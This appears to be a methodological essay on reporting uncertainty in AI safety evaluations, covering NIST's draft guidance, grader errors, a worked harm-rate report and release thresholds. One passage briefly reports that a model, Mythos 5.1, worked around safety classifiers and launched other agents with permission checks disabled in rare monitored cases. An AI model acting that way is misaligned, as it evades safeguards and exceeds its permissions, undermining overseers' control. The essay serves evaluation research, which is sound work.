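Developers revise their cards, but the revisions described here corrected claims and labels, not safety scores. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI clarified which alignment evaluations its staff had built after training the model. It added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, a useful qualification for any score of 0%.

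Anthropic corrected its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after publication. The original card had labelled several figures "Mythos" instead of "Fable" and given the wrong effort level for Fable 5's best result on Vending-Bench, a simulated business. Anyone who tried to reproduce that result from the original card would have used the wrong setting.

In research papers, checking the labels has changed the numbers, as with Kadadekar's batching flips and Amar's rule violations. A developer could check labels in the same way before publishing a card and report how many changed.

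### What the guidance asks for

The US standards agency NIST has drafted guidance on reporting benchmark results, called AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until March 31. NIST does not appear to have finalized the guidance, since a guide completed in July by an international network of government institutes still links to the draft. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) requested comments on a separate draft.

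AI 800-2 is voluntary and mainly covers capability tests. According to Executive Gov, a news site about the US government, it advises evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors and to qualify their claims. As quoted in Princeton University's comment, the draft names two sources of variation that add together, the random sampling of responses and the hypothetical sampling of test items. It also warns that the analysis may leave out factors such as prompt format and the task environment, which can shift results randomly or systematically.

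This division works well for tests with an answer key, but in a safety test the grader's systematic mistakes belong to neither source.

The Princeton researchers want the final version to require repeated runs and have evaluators publish the variance for each task, whereas the draft treats the number of trials per item as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They also ask for worst-case outcomes alongside averages. Their study, which ran each task five times, shows that grading errors can distort these additional statistics too. An agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. When the researchers removed the tasks with known grading errors, predictability scores improved for nearly all the agents.

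The draft also suggests publishing results for individual items. Developers have good reasons not to publish harmful prompts, but they could publish a table of prompt numbers, categories and labels without the text. Outsiders could then calculate their own standard errors and see which labels changed between two models.

*Best Practice* (July 2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (cited in earlier sections as NAAIMES), gives more specific advice on graders. It tells evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, check the grader for bias, use the same rubric and graders for every model, and document each change to the rubric. According to the guide, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires evidence that model evaluations are valid and reproducible.

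The guide does not cover refusal testing, agent testing or how to interpret results. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that members of the network discussed open questions about testing agents when they met in Seoul in July.

Tamba's results on borderline items are a good reason to also report how often the grader disagrees with itself. For agents, a report should give the memory and time limits and describe how the software enforced them, because changing only these settings moved a success rate by 6 points in Anthropic's resource experiment.

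Safety reports should list rare changes toward harm separately, because an average can hide them. Anthropic's 5.1 card does something similar for real use. It describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or launched other agents with permission checks disabled, and reports that these occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

### A model report

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and collects two responses to each at temperature 1, using a different seed each time. The grader flags 120 of the 2,000 responses, or 6.0%. It flags both responses to 34 of the requests and only one response to another 52.

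#### The interval for random error

The evaluator averages the two labels for each prompt and calculates the standard error from the 1,000 averages. The standard error is 0.66 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from 4.7% to 7.3%. This interval covers the choice of prompts, the randomness of the responses and the grader's inconsistency, because the grader labelled each response separately.

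Readers may also want to know how much the score would change if the same prompts were rerun. The two responses received different labels on 5.2% of prompts, so the variance within prompts is 0.026. A rerun with two responses per prompt would therefore give a score within 1 percentage point of the original about 95% of the time. Regrading the saved responses changes 30 of the 2,000 labels. The report gives that figure separately, as a check on the grader, because the interval already includes the grader's variation.

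#### The correction for grader mistakes

Next, people read all 120 flagged responses and a random 30% of the others, without seeing the grader's labels. They judge 66 of the flagged responses harmful. Among the 564 unflagged responses they read, they find three harmful ones that the grader missed, which implies about ten in total. The corrected harm rate is 76 out of 2,000, or 3.8%.

The correction lowers the score by 2.2 points and has a standard error of 0.24 points, because people read only some of the unflagged responses. The choice of prompts and responses contributes a standard error of 0.53 points, if harmful responses cluster by prompt in the same way as flags do. The combined standard error is 0.58 points, which gives an interval from 2.7% to 4.9%. The upper end is only approximate, because it would change if people had found, say, six missed responses instead of three.

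#### The range for deliberate choices

The evaluator then changes one setting at a time.

| Choice | Main result | Result with the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grader | 6.0% flagged | 4.9% and 8.1% with two other graders |
| Temperature | 6.0% flagged at temperature 1 | 4.6% flagged at temperature 0 |
| Provider | 6.0% flagged on the developer's service | 6.9% flagged on another company's service |
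| Definition of harm | 3.8% after correction | 5.1% if partial answers count as harmful |

These results come from deliberate choices, not random draws, so they should not go into the ± figure. Messing likewise recommends averaging over random sources of variation within a chosen design and reporting the effect of fixed choices beside the main estimate.

A range also has weaknesses, because it widens as the evaluator tries more alternatives and it includes random error. For instance, the 0.9-point difference between providers has a standard error of about 0.5 points and could easily be due to chance. The grader row shows how much the score depends on correction. If the human review is sound, correcting either of the other graders' scores should also give a rate near 3.8%, and the definition of harm would then matter more than the choice of grader.

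The developer should choose the main settings before seeing any results. Otherwise it could truthfully publish the 4.6% from temperature 0. In Messing's simulation, averaging over several graders and instruction wordings reduced the range a developer could exploit this way by roughly 43%.

#### The published text

The result would fit in a short paragraph:

> The grader flagged 120 of 2,000 responses to 1,000 requests (6.0%; 95% interval for similar requests, 4.7% to 7.3%). Human reviewers read 684 of the 2,000 responses, and correcting the flagged rate with their labels gives a harm rate of 3.8% (2.7% to 4.9%). Using other graders, temperature 0 or another provider gave flagged rates from 4.6% to 8.1%. Counting partial answers as harmful would raise the corrected rate to 5.1%. The grader changed 1.5% of its labels when it graded the same responses again.

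An appendix would then list the model version, sampling settings, system prompt, provider, dates, rubric and number of failed requests.

A safety report should also show which labels changed from the previous model. Suppose that, with one response per prompt, 31 prompts drew a harmful response only from the old model and 29 only from the new one. The harm rate has barely changed, but six of those 29 prompts are about explosives, and no explosives prompt changed in the other direction. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all six would go the same way about 3% of the time. With a dozen categories, however, the chance of seeing such a pattern in at least one could be as high as 30%. The developer should report the six changes and collect more responses to the explosives prompts before deciding whether the new model is worse.

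### How much to decompose

The model report divides uncertainty into three kinds but doesn't estimate a variance component for every source. Researchers disagree about how much further safety reports should go.

Wang favors a simple method and recommends starting with one figure for total noise. Across many capability tests, the variance of the difference between two models' labels on the same question was close to the variance of one model's labels:

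variance of (A − B) ≈ m(1 − m)

where m is model A's score. The standard error of the difference is then about the same as that of a single score. For a harm rate of 6% on 1,000 prompts with one response each, it is 0.75 points, so differences above about 1.5 points are significant. Readers can apply this rule to published scores even when the developer gives no intervals.

When the two models have the same variance, the rule is equivalent to assuming that their labels have a correlation of 0.5. If harmful responses to the same prompts were uncorrelated, the difference would have to exceed 2.1 points. Wang attributes the regularity to developers' use of similar training data and methods. Like Wang's other findings, the rule still needs testing on refusals.

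Pairing and averaging can be enough to rank models. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model. Both were tested on the same 500 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, but an analysis that did not pair the results by task could not show which run was better. With pairing, the difference was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five successive versions from each run raised it to 3.5 standard errors.

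Wang also shows why one error bar per model isn't enough for every comparison. Two similar models may succeed on nearly the same questions, so the difference between their scores varies less than the difference between either one's score and an unrelated model's. A leaderboard with a single ± in each row omits this information. A system card that compares a new model with its predecessor involves only one pair, so it could easily report the paired difference and its interval.

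The argument for a full decomposition is that a total noise figure based on one grader omits the effect of that grader's consistent tendencies on scores. Messing's approach also helps evaluators decide what to do next. If one grader's average differs greatly from the others', they should consider recalibrating or removing it. If graders disagree mainly about particular responses, they should read those responses.

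The main conclusion of Messing's safety analysis does not depend on any single grader. The three grader-related components made up 73% of the variance with all three graders, and 68% to 83% when any one was dropped. In simulations under the standard assumptions, the method always identified the design change that would help most. Messing still advises using it as a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule, because its recommendations depend on which graders and wordings the pilot includes.

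The two positions mostly concern different uses of a score, so they conflict less than they seem to. A paired comparison is usually enough for two versions of a model scored by the same grader, provided the grader makes mistakes at similar rates on both.

A claim about the harm rate itself needs further evidence, mostly human labels. A variance decomposition can't replace these labels because it doesn't detect errors that all the graders share.

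A developer can get a valid interval without splitting the random error into components, because the prompt averages already include all of it. Splitting it helps the developer make the next test more precise or find out why a score changed. Reporting each component to a tenth of a percent would add false precision, especially with only three graders.

Testing every combination would also cost more than reporting the main result and the alternatives. In the model report, these take 5,000 responses, about 11,000 verdicts and 684 human labels. At two minutes per label, the human reading would take about 23 hours. Running all combinations of the three graders, two temperatures and two providers, with two responses per prompt, would take 8,000 responses and 24,000 verdicts. This would show, for example, whether a provider's chat template weakens refusals only at temperature 1, but few system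 cards would need that detail. A developer with less money could use the other graders on a random quarter of the responses, and should cut the human reading last.

### Decisions near a threshold

Suppose the developer may release the model only if its harm rate is below 5%. The model fails on its raw score of 6.0% but passes on its corrected score of 3.8%, and even the top of the corrected score's interval, 4.9%, is below the limit. If partial answers count as harmful, however, the model fails with a score of 5.1%. Testing more prompts would not settle whether the model passes, because that depends on the definition of harm. The developer therefore has to set that definition before the test.

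The developer also has to decide how to allow for random error. If the whole interval must lie below 5%, a model passes only with a corrected score below about 3.9%. This rule protects users well because a model with a true rate of 5% would rarely pass, but a model with a true rate of 3.8% would fail almost half the time. To give that model a 90% chance of passing, the developer would need about 2.5 times as many prompts and human labels. Whether the extra data is worth paying for depends on how much harm a wrong release could do.

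Some results are too uncertain to support either verdict. On a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared too easy to distinguish strong models from one another. "Inconclusive" is a reasonable third option, provided the developer decides in advance how it will respond to such a result.
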